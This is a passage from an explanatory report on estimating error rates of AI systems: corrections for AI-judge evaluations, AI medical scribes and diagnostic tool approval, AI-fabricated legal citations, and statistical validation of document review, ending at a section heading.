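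*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that Rogan-Gladen stays unbiased when the human-marked outputs have a different error rate from the rest, while other methods may not. Suppose the company collects a set in which half of the summaries are wrong, to measure the catch rate well. The judge would flag 41% of that set, 9 points below the true 50%. PPI would add those 9 points to the judge's 11% and report an error rate of 20%. Rogan-Gladen would still give 11.5%, because it takes only the catch rate and the false alarm rate from that set.

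Neither method helps much with the original batch, where only 1.5% of the summaries seemed to be wrong. A judge with the same catch rate and false alarm rate would disagree with people on about 2.3% of them, so there would be more disagreements than errors. With 200 human marks, ordinary PPI would give a margin of error about a quarter wider than the human marks alone would give. PPI++ with the best λ would be as precise as about 280 human marks alone. Even this is optimistic, because three errors are too few to estimate λ well.

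*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for such small samples. It estimates the error rate together with the judge's catch rate and false alarm rate, but keeps the two judge rates within a plausible range based on the human marks. This adds some bias but reduces random variation. In the paper's tests, the squared error was up to about 9% lower than with comparable methods. A version that grouped outputs by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative.

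All of these methods treat the human marks as correct. If people catch only 60% of the errors, the corrected estimate will settle at about 60% of the true rate, however many outputs the AI judge reads. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study in which clinicians working alone found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. The automated reviewer may have flagged too much, since a change in instructions alone can make a larger difference than this. But if it was mostly right, correcting its estimate to match the clinicians' marks would have made the estimate less accurate.

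### Weak and reused judges

The Rogan-Gladen correction divides by *s* − *f*, which statisticians call *Youden's J*. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags wrong and correct outputs equally often. The judge in the example has a J of 0.78, so a mistake of one percentage point in the flagged share changes the estimate by 1.3 points. If J is 0.2, the same mistake changes the estimate by 5 points. PPI++ is less affected by a bad judge because λ shrinks towards zero, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the human marks.

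A judge can also be good at checking one model and bad at checking another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used two AI judges to mark the answers of two smaller models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to difficult test questions:

| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Maths | Gemma 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
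| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 | 0.18 | 0.53 |

Using a judge's error rates on one model's biology answers to correct the judge's marks for the other model could give a badly wrong estimate. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, reusing error rates this way led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

The same thing could happen with the complaint summaries. Suppose the judge catches 80% of the old model's errors and wrongly flags 2% of correct summaries, and the old model's true error rate is 8%. A new model has an error rate of 10%, but writes so smoothly that the judge catches only half of its errors. The judge flags 6.8% of the new summaries. Correcting this figure using the old catch rate gives an estimated error rate of 6.2%, so the company would switch to the new model, believing it more accurate.

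Lee and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply here, because it requires the judge's marks to depend only on whether an output is correct. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and comparing the results before reusing a correction. Reuse then saves less work, because people have to mark outputs from both models.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Different AI judges often make the same mistakes, which limits how many more errors can be caught by using several. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, made ten judges by giving five open models two different prompts each, then asked them to choose the better of two answers. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21. By the same formula as for claims that share a document, the ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges would.

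Stronger models made fewer mistakes but had more of them in common. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. Although they come from different companies, they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had found that models' errors are more alike when the models are more accurate or come from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even specialised scoring models made many of the same mistakes as general language models.

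When AI judges tend to catch the same errors, capture-recapture also underestimates the total. If two judges each catch 60 of 100 errors independently, they should have about 36 in common, and the formula gives the right total of 100. If the correlation between their catches is 0.5, they will have about 48 in common, and the formula gives 75.

A second model can still be worth adding. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review combined with one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the combination wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

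Human checkers' findings tend to overlap less than AI checkers' do. In Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 scientists assessed 2,960 criticisms of research papers from human and AI reviewers. Pairs of AI reviewers raised the same points 21% of the time, compared with 3% for pairs of people. Each AI review could include at most five points, while people could raise as many as they liked, so the two percentages aren't perfectly comparable.

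Shi and colleagues found a smaller difference in the same direction. The correlation between the errors of Sonnet and Gemini was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between either model and a committee of people working without AI help. For the complaint summaries, an employee who reads the complaint first is therefore likely to catch more of the errors an AI judge missed than a second AI judge of similar ability would.

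## Medicine: clinical notes and diagnostic tools

AI tools that look for disease in medical images usually have to reach a stated accuracy before a US hospital can buy them. AI scribes rarely have to meet such a requirement, because a clinician is supposed to read and sign every note they draft. The buyer therefore has to decide on a minimum accuracy, and the buyer in Ontario did not set one.

### Ontario's test of AI scribes

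Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, approved 20 suppliers of AI scribes for a scheme that began in April 2025. Bidders needed at least 371 of 530 points. The accuracy of their notes was worth 20 points, or 4%, while a bidder's presence in Ontario was worth 159. Accuracy had no minimum score, so a system could get zero for it and still win approval, according to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). The approved systems averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy.

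To score accuracy, Supply Ontario sent every bidder the same two simulated consultations, and medical professionals assessed the notes. They found problems with all 20 approved systems:

| Problem | Approved systems |
|---|---|
| Recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 of 20 |
| Invented information | 9 of 20 |
| Missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test | 17 of 20 |
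| Missed such details in both tests | 6 of 20 |

Some of the invented details could affect a patient's care. Notes included blood tests that nobody had mentioned, or the phrase "no masses found" when the recording contained nothing about masses.

The auditor recommended giving accuracy more weight in future purchases and setting a minimum score for it. Supply Ontario rejected the first recommendation and accepted the second, although it said the purpose of minimum scores was to emphasise security and privacy. Suppliers had generated these notes offline, and Supply Ontario agreed to consider live demonstrations in future.

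The auditor's findings apply to tools in use up to the summer of 2025, according to the C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), which summarizes a meeting where the auditor presented them. The products may have improved since then.

### What two recordings can establish

Two notes are almost useless for estimating one system's error rate. If both are correct, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is 78%. If both are wrong, the lower limit is 22%, so the system might still get most notes right. If one is correct and one is wrong, the exact 95% interval runs from about 1% to 99%. These limits also assume that the two consultations are a random sample of the ones the system will handle, but these were simulations.

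The test is also a poor way to rank suppliers. Suppose one system makes a serious error in 10% of notes and another in 30%. With two recordings each, the worse system will match or beat the better one about 57% of the time.

The 40 notes from all 20 systems don't make up for this either, because they cover only two conversations. If 12 of the 20 systems got the same drug wrong, its name may have been unusually hard to make out, so we can't conclude that 60% will get the next drug wrong.

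Testing a system on two recordings can still reveal a fault. If the system replaces a clearly spoken drug name with another, a buyer may decide that one such mistake is enough to reject it. Passing both tests is much weaker evidence that the system is reliable, since a system that records the wrong drug in one note out of ten would pass both 81% of the time.

To rule out a 10% error rate, reviewers would need 29 correct notes from 29 different consultations per supplier, or 580 notes for 20 suppliers. That is a modest amount of reading compared with how much doctors use these products. A later national programme, which drew partly on Ontario's work, covers about 1.2 million consultations a month, according to the C.D. Howe Institute. The programme included vendor testing and live demonstrations.

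### How good human notes are

A sensible minimum score also depends on how well clinicians write notes without AI. In April 2026, Ashok Reddy and colleagues published a comparison of AI and human notes for the US Veterans Health Administration. Eleven AI scribes and 18 human note-takers worked from recordings of five standardized primary care cases, and 30 raters scored the notes out of 50 without knowing who or what had written them. HealthDay (2026) reports that the human notes scored higher in every case. The gap was largest for a patient with acute back pain, where the human notes averaged 43.8 and the AI notes 20.3. Across the cases, the AI notes scored furthest below the human notes on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness.

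Two of the recordings included accents, one had background noise and one had someone speaking through a mask. The Hospitalist reports that the gap was wider with the noise and the mask. The human note-takers weren't working in a real clinic, so their notes may have been better than a busy doctor's.

These scores aren't error rates, because a well-organised note can still contain the wrong dose. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) is a better source for a human error rate. It compared notes by an AI scribe with notes that doctors wrote from recordings of 97 real visits. Specialists who didn't know which notes were which found invented content in 20% of the doctors' notes and 31% of the AI's.

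The doctors' notes scored 4.25 out of 5 for overall quality and the AI's scored 4.20, but reviewers preferred the AI's note more often (47% to 39%). The researchers had excluded recordings with very poor sound, which may partly explain why the AI did so much better than in the Veterans study. All of them also had ties to Suki, which makes the scribe. The doctors' 20% is less reliable than a rate based on 97 notes would usually be, because only five doctors wrote them, one for each specialty.

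Still, a buyer who allowed invented content in at most 1% of notes would be setting a far stricter limit than these doctors met. A limit of "no worse than a doctor" would be easier to defend, and the AI in this study would have failed it on invented content.

An earlier test produced a higher error rate, mostly because it also counted omissions. Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, turned 11 real consultations into scripts, which researchers and trainee doctors read aloud to two commercial scribes. The trainees then found 127 errors, 88 of them omissions. The errors appeared in 31 of the 44 draft notes, or 70%. The usual 95% interval is 56% to 82%, but it should be wider because each script produced four of the notes.

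### Performance goals for diagnostic tools

Regulators judge a diagnostic tool on two rates. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with a condition whom the tool flags, like a reviewer's catch rate. *Specificity* is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. A single accuracy figure would be misleading, because if 3% of patients have a disease, a tool that never flags anyone is 97% accurate.

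In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a version of Aidoc's BriefCase-Triage that looks for brain aneurysms on CT scans and alerts staff to suspected cases. The test used scans from six US sites, according to the consultancy Innolitics' *BriefCase-Triage* (2026). A second page from Innolitics lists the goals and results:

| Measure | Goal | Result | 95% confidence interval |
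|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 87.8% | 83.1% to 91.6% |
| Specificity | 80% | 91.6% | 87.9% to 94.5% |

Both intervals lie entirely above 80%. Requiring this is like accepting a batch only when the upper limit on its error rate is below the threshold. A small test could fail despite a similar result. If the tool had found 44 of 50 aneurysms, or 88%, the exact interval would have started at about 76%.

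Some clearances explicitly apply the goal to the lower limit. For one chest X-ray tool listed by Innolitics, the lower limits for sensitivity and specificity had to exceed 85%. The tool narrowly met the sensitivity goal for collapsed lungs, at 88.9% with a lower limit of 85.6%.

Other goals apply to the estimate itself. The first AI that the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis on its own, for diabetic eye disease, met its sensitivity goal of 85% with an estimate of 87.2%, although the lower end of the confidence interval was 81.8%. Its specificity goal was 82.5%. Goals can differ even for the same disease, and a later tool's were 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity, according to Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* (2022).

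A tool can meet both goals even if most of its alerts are wrong. Another version of BriefCase-Triage had a sensitivity of 91.7% and a specificity of 91.4%, but Innolitics reports that only 22.2% of its alerts would be correct. These figures imply that about 26 scans in 1,000 show the condition. The tool would correctly flag 24 of those and wrongly flag about 84 of the other 974, so 24 of its 108 alerts would be correct.

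Whether a sensitivity of 80% is acceptable depends on how the tool is used. A triage alert moves a scan up the radiologist's queue, so a false alarm wastes a little time and a missed case waits its normal turn. The same sensitivity would be alarming if nobody else read the scans.

The FDA's conditions for one new type of device, which Innolitics reproduces, also require enough cases from each important patient group to calculate a confidence interval for that group. The developer must specify the goals, hypotheses and sample size calculation before the test.

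In April 2026, the FDA refused to relax this system, as Serebrov (2026) reports in *FDA says no to partial 510(k) exemption for some AI devices*. The company Harrison.ai had asked the agency to exempt some diagnostic AI from review before sale if the maker already had clearance for a similar device and a robust plan for monitoring the new one in use. The radiologists' society RSNA had opposed the exemption because AI failures "may be silent", as when nobody notices a missed finding.

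Scribes largely fall outside these rules. The FDA's revised guidance on software that supports clinical decisions doesn't address most of the documentation tools now reaching clinics, according to the law firm Covington's *What FDA guidance means for the future of health software* (2026). In Canada, a participant at the C.D. Howe meeting said scribes generally fall outside the medical device rules. England's rules are stricter. The Auditor General of Ontario reports that NHS England told hospitals and clinicians in April 2025 to use only scribes registered as Class I medical devices, the lowest-risk class, and that suppliers must meet clinical requirements on accuracy.

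### The clinician's signature

The main argument against an accuracy threshold for AI scribes is that a draft becomes part of the medical record only after a doctor who was in the room has read, corrected and signed it, so every note already gets a full check. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account of using a scribe in a cardiology clinic, says the clinician "remains fully responsible for what is signed". Doctors' own notes never had to meet an error limit either.

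*For the record*, an overview of voice technology in dentistry and other healthcare, cites evidence that review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech recognition often produces obvious nonsense, which is easier to notice than a wrong dose in a fluent note. The cardiologists' scribe, for example, turned the heart drug nebivolol into the Dutch for "patient reports no fun".

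Responsibility for a note also doesn't guarantee that the doctor will find its errors. If a doctor catches a share *s* of the serious errors, and the signed record may contain them at a rate of at most *L*, then the highest acceptable rate in the drafts is

L / (1 − s)

If one signed note in 1,000 may contain a serious error, the limits are:

| Share of serious errors the doctor catches | Highest acceptable rate in drafts |
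|---|---|
| One-third | 0.15% |
| 60% | 0.25% |
| 90% | 1% |
| 99% | 10% |

The signature therefore raises the threshold for drafts, but it makes a threshold unnecessary only if doctors catch nearly everything. In the earlier study of AI-drafted patient messages, they caught a third of the planted errors at best. Doctors may do better with notes on their own patients, but nobody seems to have measured this. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow who has tested scribes, told Federal Practitioner that there is no research on the edited note that enters the patient's chart (the article is on The Hospitalist's website). Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) argue in *From authoring to editing* that the safeguard works only if the reviewer can find the errors and the review actually takes place, and that the published evidence covers neither condition.

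Doctors probably miss many errors. Omissions are the most common type in most studies, and Biro and colleagues point out that finding one means recalling what the patient said, which is harder after several more appointments. Doctors also have little time to check. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in Hawaii in which frequent users spent an average of 5.6 minutes on the notes for each appointment, down from 7.1. Their notes averaged 6,121 characters, or roughly 1,000 words, which take about four minutes to read carefully. That leaves less than two minutes for corrections.

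Doctors' own reports can't establish how accurate the notes are, because a doctor who overlooks an omission will report that the note needed no edits. The Hawaii pilot relied on such reports for its evidence on safety. Users rated 494 of more than 25,600 notes. They gave 86.6% of the rated notes one of the top two marks for accuracy and reported that 21.1% needed no edits.

Clinicians tend to use the better drafts. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) describes an automated check of 1,570 AI-drafted replies to patients. The 132 drafts that clinicians used averaged 0.27 errors each, compared with 0.69 in those they discarded. But some subtle errors, such as failing to tell a patient to seek urgent care, were slightly more common in the drafts they used. The clinicians may have corrected some of these errors before sending the replies.

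Ontario didn't require doctors to confirm in the software that they had checked a note. The auditor recommended adding this step, and Supply Ontario promised to look into whether it was feasible. A confirmation would create a record, but a doctor can click a button without reading the note. In the UC Davis pilot, the amount of editing varied widely, with individual physicians changing between 1.9% and 69.3% of the AI-written words.

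A hospital could measure the safeguard directly by comparing a random sample of *signed* notes with the recordings. It would have to do this quickly because the recordings may not be kept for long; the supplier in Hawaii deleted them after 30 days.

### One dangerous medication error in 1,000 notes

It makes sense to set a strict limit on medication errors. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) found that errors in drug names, doses and instructions made up 18.5% of the safety-related feedback clinicians sent through a scribe app. In one note that Fox and colleagues examined, the scribe wrote nifedipine, a blood pressure drug, in place of the ibuprofen a patient took for cramps.

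Suppose a hospital wants to show that fewer than one signed note in 1,000 contains a dangerous medication error, such as a wrong drug or a missing allergy that could cause serious harm. To show this with 95% confidence, reviewers need to check 2,995 randomly chosen notes and find no such errors. If the hospital wants to allow for one error, it needs a sample of about 4,740 notes, and for two, about 6,290, but it has to choose the sample size before the review begins. At ten minutes a note, even the smallest sample takes about 500 hours to review.

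Reviewers who catch only 60% of dangerous errors would need about 5,000 clean notes. The scribe's true error rate also has to be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. If the true rate is one in 2,000, a sample of 2,995 notes will be clean only 22% of the time, compared with 74% if the rate is one in 10,000.

Showing that a scribe is unsafe can take much less work. In a planned sample of 300 notes, two dangerous errors would be enough to conclude that the rate is above one in 1,000. A scribe that makes such an error in 1% of notes would make at least two about 80% of the time. A hospital could start with this smaller sample and review the large one only if the scribe makes fewer than two dangerous errors.

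### Checking every note against the patient record

Software can check every note for many medication errors by comparing it with information the hospital already has. It can check each drug and dose in the plan against the prescriptions the doctor issued that day, and each current medicine against the patient's medication list. To find omissions, it can check whether each allergy and medicine on record appears in the note.

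*Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* gives examples of errors such a check could catch. In simulated medication histories, a scribe that could also see the medicines on video got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong. Eight of the errors were in drug names and eight were in strengths or forms. In one case, the scribe recorded a combination of dutasteride and tamsulosin as solifenacin and tamsulosin. If the patient's record listed the right product, a simple comparison would flag the difference.

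AI can check statements that don't fit a list. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in summaries of hospital stays. At that rate, if each note contains ten such statements and the disagreements are independent, about half the notes would contain at least one disagreement. A doctor could use the checker to decide where to look, but a hospital shouldn't let it approve notes alone. Measuring how many dangerous errors it catches would require a separate test with planted errors.

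The record has errors too. It may omit a medicine the patient bought without a prescription, or still list drugs the patient stopped taking years ago. If the doctor changes a dose during the visit but forgets to update the prescription, the software will flag a correct note. And if the patient mentions a new allergy that the scribe leaves out, the note will match the record even though both are wrong. Finding that kind of error requires someone to listen to the recording, so the hospital should use its human checking hours for that.

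## Law: court filings and document review

Lawyers use AI for two kinds of work with nearly opposite standards. A single invented case in a brief, the written argument a party files in court, can lead to a fine. But when a party searches its own files for documents the other side has requested, courts accept that it will miss some, and the party usually uses a random sample to show that it didn't miss too many.

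### The duty to check every citation

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal trial court certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. Professional conduct rules add duties to be competent, be honest with the court and supervise assistants. None of these rules permits even a small share of invented cases.

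The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied a similar rule for appeals in March 2026. Judge John Bush's opinion in *Whiting v. City of Athens* lists more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations in briefs by two Tennessee lawyers. The judges did not count typos or anything only arguably false. They ordered the lawyers to supply a copy of every authority they had cited, highlight each quotation, state whether they had used generative AI and explain how they had checked the citations. The lawyers replied that the order was void.

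The Sixth Circuit fined two lawyers $15,000 each and made them pay the other side's legal fees for the appeal and double costs, according to LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026). The court didn't expressly find that AI had produced the fake citations. Judge Bush wrote that even one fake case can justify a sanction, and that the real cases in a brief don't make up for it. Quoting a California court, he added that no filing should contain a citation that a lawyer hasn't personally read and verified.

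Three weeks later, the same court ruled on a court-appointed defense lawyer who admitted using AI. Reed Smith's *What happens when artificial intelligence meets legal briefs* explains that the lawyer had a staff member draft the briefs with Westlaw's CoCounsel, an AI tool for law firms, and didn't check them properly. One brief still had the file name "CoCounsel Skill Results". In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris*, the lawyer conceded that three quotations appeared in no legal authority and that the briefs misrepresented two cases. The court removed the lawyer from the case and refused payment for the appeal, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026). The lawyer had no disciplinary record in a 40-year career.

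Ontario's rule is more explicit. Since a 2024 amendment, whoever signs a written argument in a civil case must certify that they are satisfied that every authority it lists is authentic. In June 2026, Law Times reported that a lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations has to pay $31,150 in costs to the province's legal regulator (*Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO*, 2026). An expert called it the highest such figure from any Canadian court or tribunal.

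A spot-check is no defence in these cases because the judge is ruling on one brief. If a brief cites 30 cases and one is invented, a lawyer who checks ten at random will miss it two times out of three. Even if a tool invents only 1% of its citations, each independently of the others, about a quarter of 30-citation briefs will contain at least one invented citation.

Cost also favors checking every citation. If looking up a case costs $5 and an invented one costs the firm $15,000, checking saves money when more than one citation in 3,000 is invented. A firm would need about 9,000 citations without an error to show that its tool's error rate was below that, so it is easier to look up all 30.

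### Where lawyers may check less

The American Bar Association's guidance on AI, Formal Opinion 512, is more flexible. In *From Process to Evidence*, an analysis of New York's rules on legal AI, James Williams (2026) explains that the opinion ties the amount of checking to the tool and the task. A lawyer may check less if earlier tests gave a reasonable basis for relying on the tool. Checking less makes sense for internal work, such as sorting or summarizing a large set of contracts, where a lawyer can use a sample to estimate how often the tool goes wrong.

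Williams doubts that lawyers can conclude much from their own tests of a tool. A lawyer who has tested a tool on short documents may later use it on long ones, or in another state, where it does worse.

New York adopted a policy in 2026 with a model rule that judges can choose to apply. The rule requires anyone who files a document to ensure independently that it contains no fabricated cases or statutes. This duty also covers people without a lawyer, who may have no access to a commercial legal database.

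The lawyer has to check that every cited case exists, then read each one to see whether it supports the argument. As Williams points out, the lawyer also has to redo the research to find an important case that the AI left out.

### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material. It contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. A separate British tracker reached 100 suspected or confirmed cases in October (Matthew Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

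Error rates can't be calculated from these counts because nobody knows how many filings used AI. The counts also miss every fake citation that no one noticed. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of these cases involve people representing themselves, so the total is a poor guide to how often lawyers rely on invented material.

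Charlotin doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered, and credits the decline in their number largely to better models and tools. Williams cites a study that gives this some support. Among 1,600 federal complaints, the share with text that a detector flagged as AI-written rose from about 1% in 2023 to 18% in 2026. If AI use is growing while the number of cases falls, the number of cases per AI-assisted filing has probably fallen. But the counts for the most recent quarters may still rise as Charlotin finds more decisions.

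Besides invented cases, the errors include real authorities cited for claims they don't support. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, counted such citations in 933 of the 2,203 matters in an October copy of the database. A search that checks only whether the case exists would pass all of them.

### Tests of legal research tools

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put more than 200 legal questions to three legal research products and to GPT-4. This is the best-known test of commercial tools, though it is now mostly of historical interest. The products search a legal database and pass the results to a language model, which writes the answer. One vendor had promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement.

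By that definition, the three products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. Lexis+ AI answered 65% accurately and Westlaw's tool 42%, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. The vendor's promise and these results could both be true, since a link can lead to a real case that doesn't support the answer. In one example from outside the main test, Lexis+ AI relied on an abortion ruling that the Supreme Court had since overturned. The researchers chose their questions partly to expose weaknesses, so the percentages may not match the error rate in a lawyer's ordinary work.

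LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) describes a more recent and more favourable test of commercial tools, from October 2025, in which both specialised and general AI systems matched or exceeded lawyers' accuracy on research questions. Which vendors take part may affect such comparisons. Lexis+ AI withdrew from the published sections of an earlier Vals study, according to Vals AI's *Industry Reports*. Matching lawyers' accuracy may also not be enough for a filing. Rayan Krishnan of Vals, quoted in *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds*, said that even with 70% accuracy, people's input on the other 30% was really valuable.

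In a narrower test from October 2026, Demir gave AI models a passage from a court opinion and asked which of five statements described the ruling in the case the passage cited. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the right statement with a similar one from another case, so the correct answer was "none of these". Six general language models still chose a statement in 38% to 86% of those questions.

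The models were cheap and had little or no time to reason, so stronger systems may do better. But the test reproduces a common situation in legal research, where no case supports exactly the point the lawyer wants to make. The most cautious model, which gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, chose a wrong statement in only 30% of the questions where no statement was right. But it also answered "none" in 26% of the questions where the right statement was there. The number of wrong citations halved when the best general model's answer was accepted only if a model that gives probabilities agreed. This left the other questions for a person to check.

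AI can also check citations that someone else has written. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from briefs. GPT-5, a 2025 model, caught 84.4% of them when it could look things up. Its F1 score, which combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are correct, was only 55.0%. The two figures imply that about 41% of its flags were real errors. According to Williams, the systems in this test reliably found nonexistent cases, but not wrong page numbers or misrepresented content. Such a checker could help a lawyer decide where to look first, but the lawyer would still have to read the cases it passed.

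### Recall, precision and elusion

Before a trial, each side can ask the other for relevant documents, which may be scattered among millions of emails and files. Grossman and Cormack explain that reading everything takes too much time and money in all but the smallest cases. Many parties therefore use *technology-assisted review*, in which software learns from documents people have marked and predicts which of the rest are relevant. US courts have accepted it for more than a decade.

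Relativity's *Prompt Criteria validation statistics*, a page from the manual of a widely used review program, defines three measures:

- *Recall* is the share of all relevant documents that the search found.
- *Precision* is the share of the documents marked as relevant that really are relevant.
- The *elusion rate* is the share of the discarded documents that are relevant.

When precision is low, people read or hand over irrelevant documents. Disputes tend to be about recall, because low recall means the other side doesn't get evidence it asked for.

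Nobody knows how many relevant documents are in the discard pile, but a random sample can give an estimate. This is an *elusion test*. If the review found *F* relevant documents, discarded *D* and has an elusion rate of *e*, then

recall = F / (F + e × D)

Suppose a company has found 2,000 relevant documents and discarded 100,000. Lawyers read a random 1,500 of the discarded ones and find 6 that are relevant. The elusion rate is 6/1,500, or 0.4%, which suggests that the company missed about 400 documents. Its estimated recall is 2,000/2,400, or 83%. The exact 95% interval for the elusion rate gives the range:

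| | Elusion rate | Relevant documents missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for elusion | 0.15% | 147 | 93% |
| Estimate | 0.40% | 400 | 83% |
| Upper limit for elusion | 0.87% | 870 | 70% |

This calculation treats the lawyers' decisions as correct. If they recognised only 60% of the relevant documents in the sample, the company actually missed about 667, and its recall is 75%. The Relativity manual warns that its statistics don't account for human error either.

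A low elusion rate can also hide poor recall. If the company had found only 200 relevant documents instead of 2,000, the same sample would imply a recall of 33%. The company could still truthfully report that 99.6% of the documents it discarded were irrelevant.

### Large samples with few relevant documents

The range for recall is wide because it depends mainly on the 6 relevant documents in the sample of 1,500. Sampling the whole collection instead of the discard pile has the same problem. If 2% of a collection is relevant, a random sample of 1,500 will contain only about 30 relevant documents. If the software found 25 of those, the estimated recall would again be 83%, with an exact interval from 65% to 94%.

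Review teams often overlook this, according to ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation (Part I)*, an article from a training organisation for document review specialists. They ask their software for a sample with 95% confidence and a five-point margin of error, get 383 documents, and assume that the margin applies to recall. It applies to the share of documents that are relevant. The article compares two samples of this size:

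| Relevant documents in the sample | Found by the software | Estimated recall | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 123 | 92 | 75% | 66% to 82% |
| 8 | 6 | 75% | 35% to 97% |

To get within five points in the second case, the team would probably need between 9,500 and 38,000 documents.

The sample size should therefore follow from the lowest recall the parties will accept. The second part of ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size* gives a method, which works like this for the company's 2,000 documents and a minimum recall of 75%:

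1. Work out how many relevant documents the company can miss. At 75% recall, 2,000 found documents are three-quarters of the total, so the limit is 667.
2. Divide this by the number of discarded documents. The elusion rate can be at most 0.67%.
3. Choose a sample large enough for the upper end of the interval to stay below that limit. If the true elusion rate is about 0.4%, this takes roughly 3,600 documents, of which no more than 14 can be relevant.

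The sample of 1,500 isn't large enough, since its range for recall goes down to 70%. An agreement to reach "75% recall" should state whether the estimate or the lower limit has to meet it, because the company passes if the estimate is used and fails if the lower limit is. It should also specify when the test takes place, so that the team can't keep sampling until it gets a good result.

### What recall courts accept

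No US federal rule sets a minimum recall. Rule 26 limits requests for documents to what is proportional to the needs of the case, and the lawyer who signs the response certifies that it was made after a reasonable inquiry.

Recall levels in individual cases are well below 100%. In *Global Aerospace v. Landow Aviation* (2012), a Virginia court allowed the defendants to use review software under a plan that aimed for 75%. A 2018 order in a federal price-fixing case, *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, treated recall of about 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review. The order added that a review could be adequate with lower recall or inadequate with higher recall, because the number and nature of the missed documents also matter. By that standard, the company's 83% would look respectable, although the true figure could be near the bottom of the band around that estimate.

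Parties can also agree on a procedure, such as The Future Society & IEEE's *Model Protocol for Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* (2023), which includes worked examples and guidance on sample sizes.

### Validating generative AI review

A generative AI model can follow written instructions that describe what is relevant, instead of learning from documents that people have marked. The 2026 version of the Relativity manual applies the older statistics to this kind of review. The model gives each document a score, people mark a random sample from the whole collection, and the software calculates recall, precision and elusion with exact 95% intervals. The team then chooses a cutoff score above which documents count as relevant. A lower cutoff finds more relevant documents but also includes more irrelevant ones.

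Williams argues that the statistical methods behind document review don't carry over to AI-written documents, because each one is unique and can take as much work to check as to write. But a model that only sorts documents does the same job as the older software. The collection is fixed and people can label a sample at a reasonable cost, so the sampling methods should work equally well for both.

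The Relativity procedure has some gaps that a party should close before relying on it in court. It tests the instructions early in the review, so it doesn't show that the finished review was complete. If the team rewrites the instructions after seeing the errors, it needs a new sample. The recall figure also leaves out documents that the model couldn't process, which have a separate error rate. If the model can't read 10% of the relevant documents and finds 90% of the rest, it has found only 81% of all the relevant documents. People have to review the unreadable files separately.

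### A percentage or a reasonable effort

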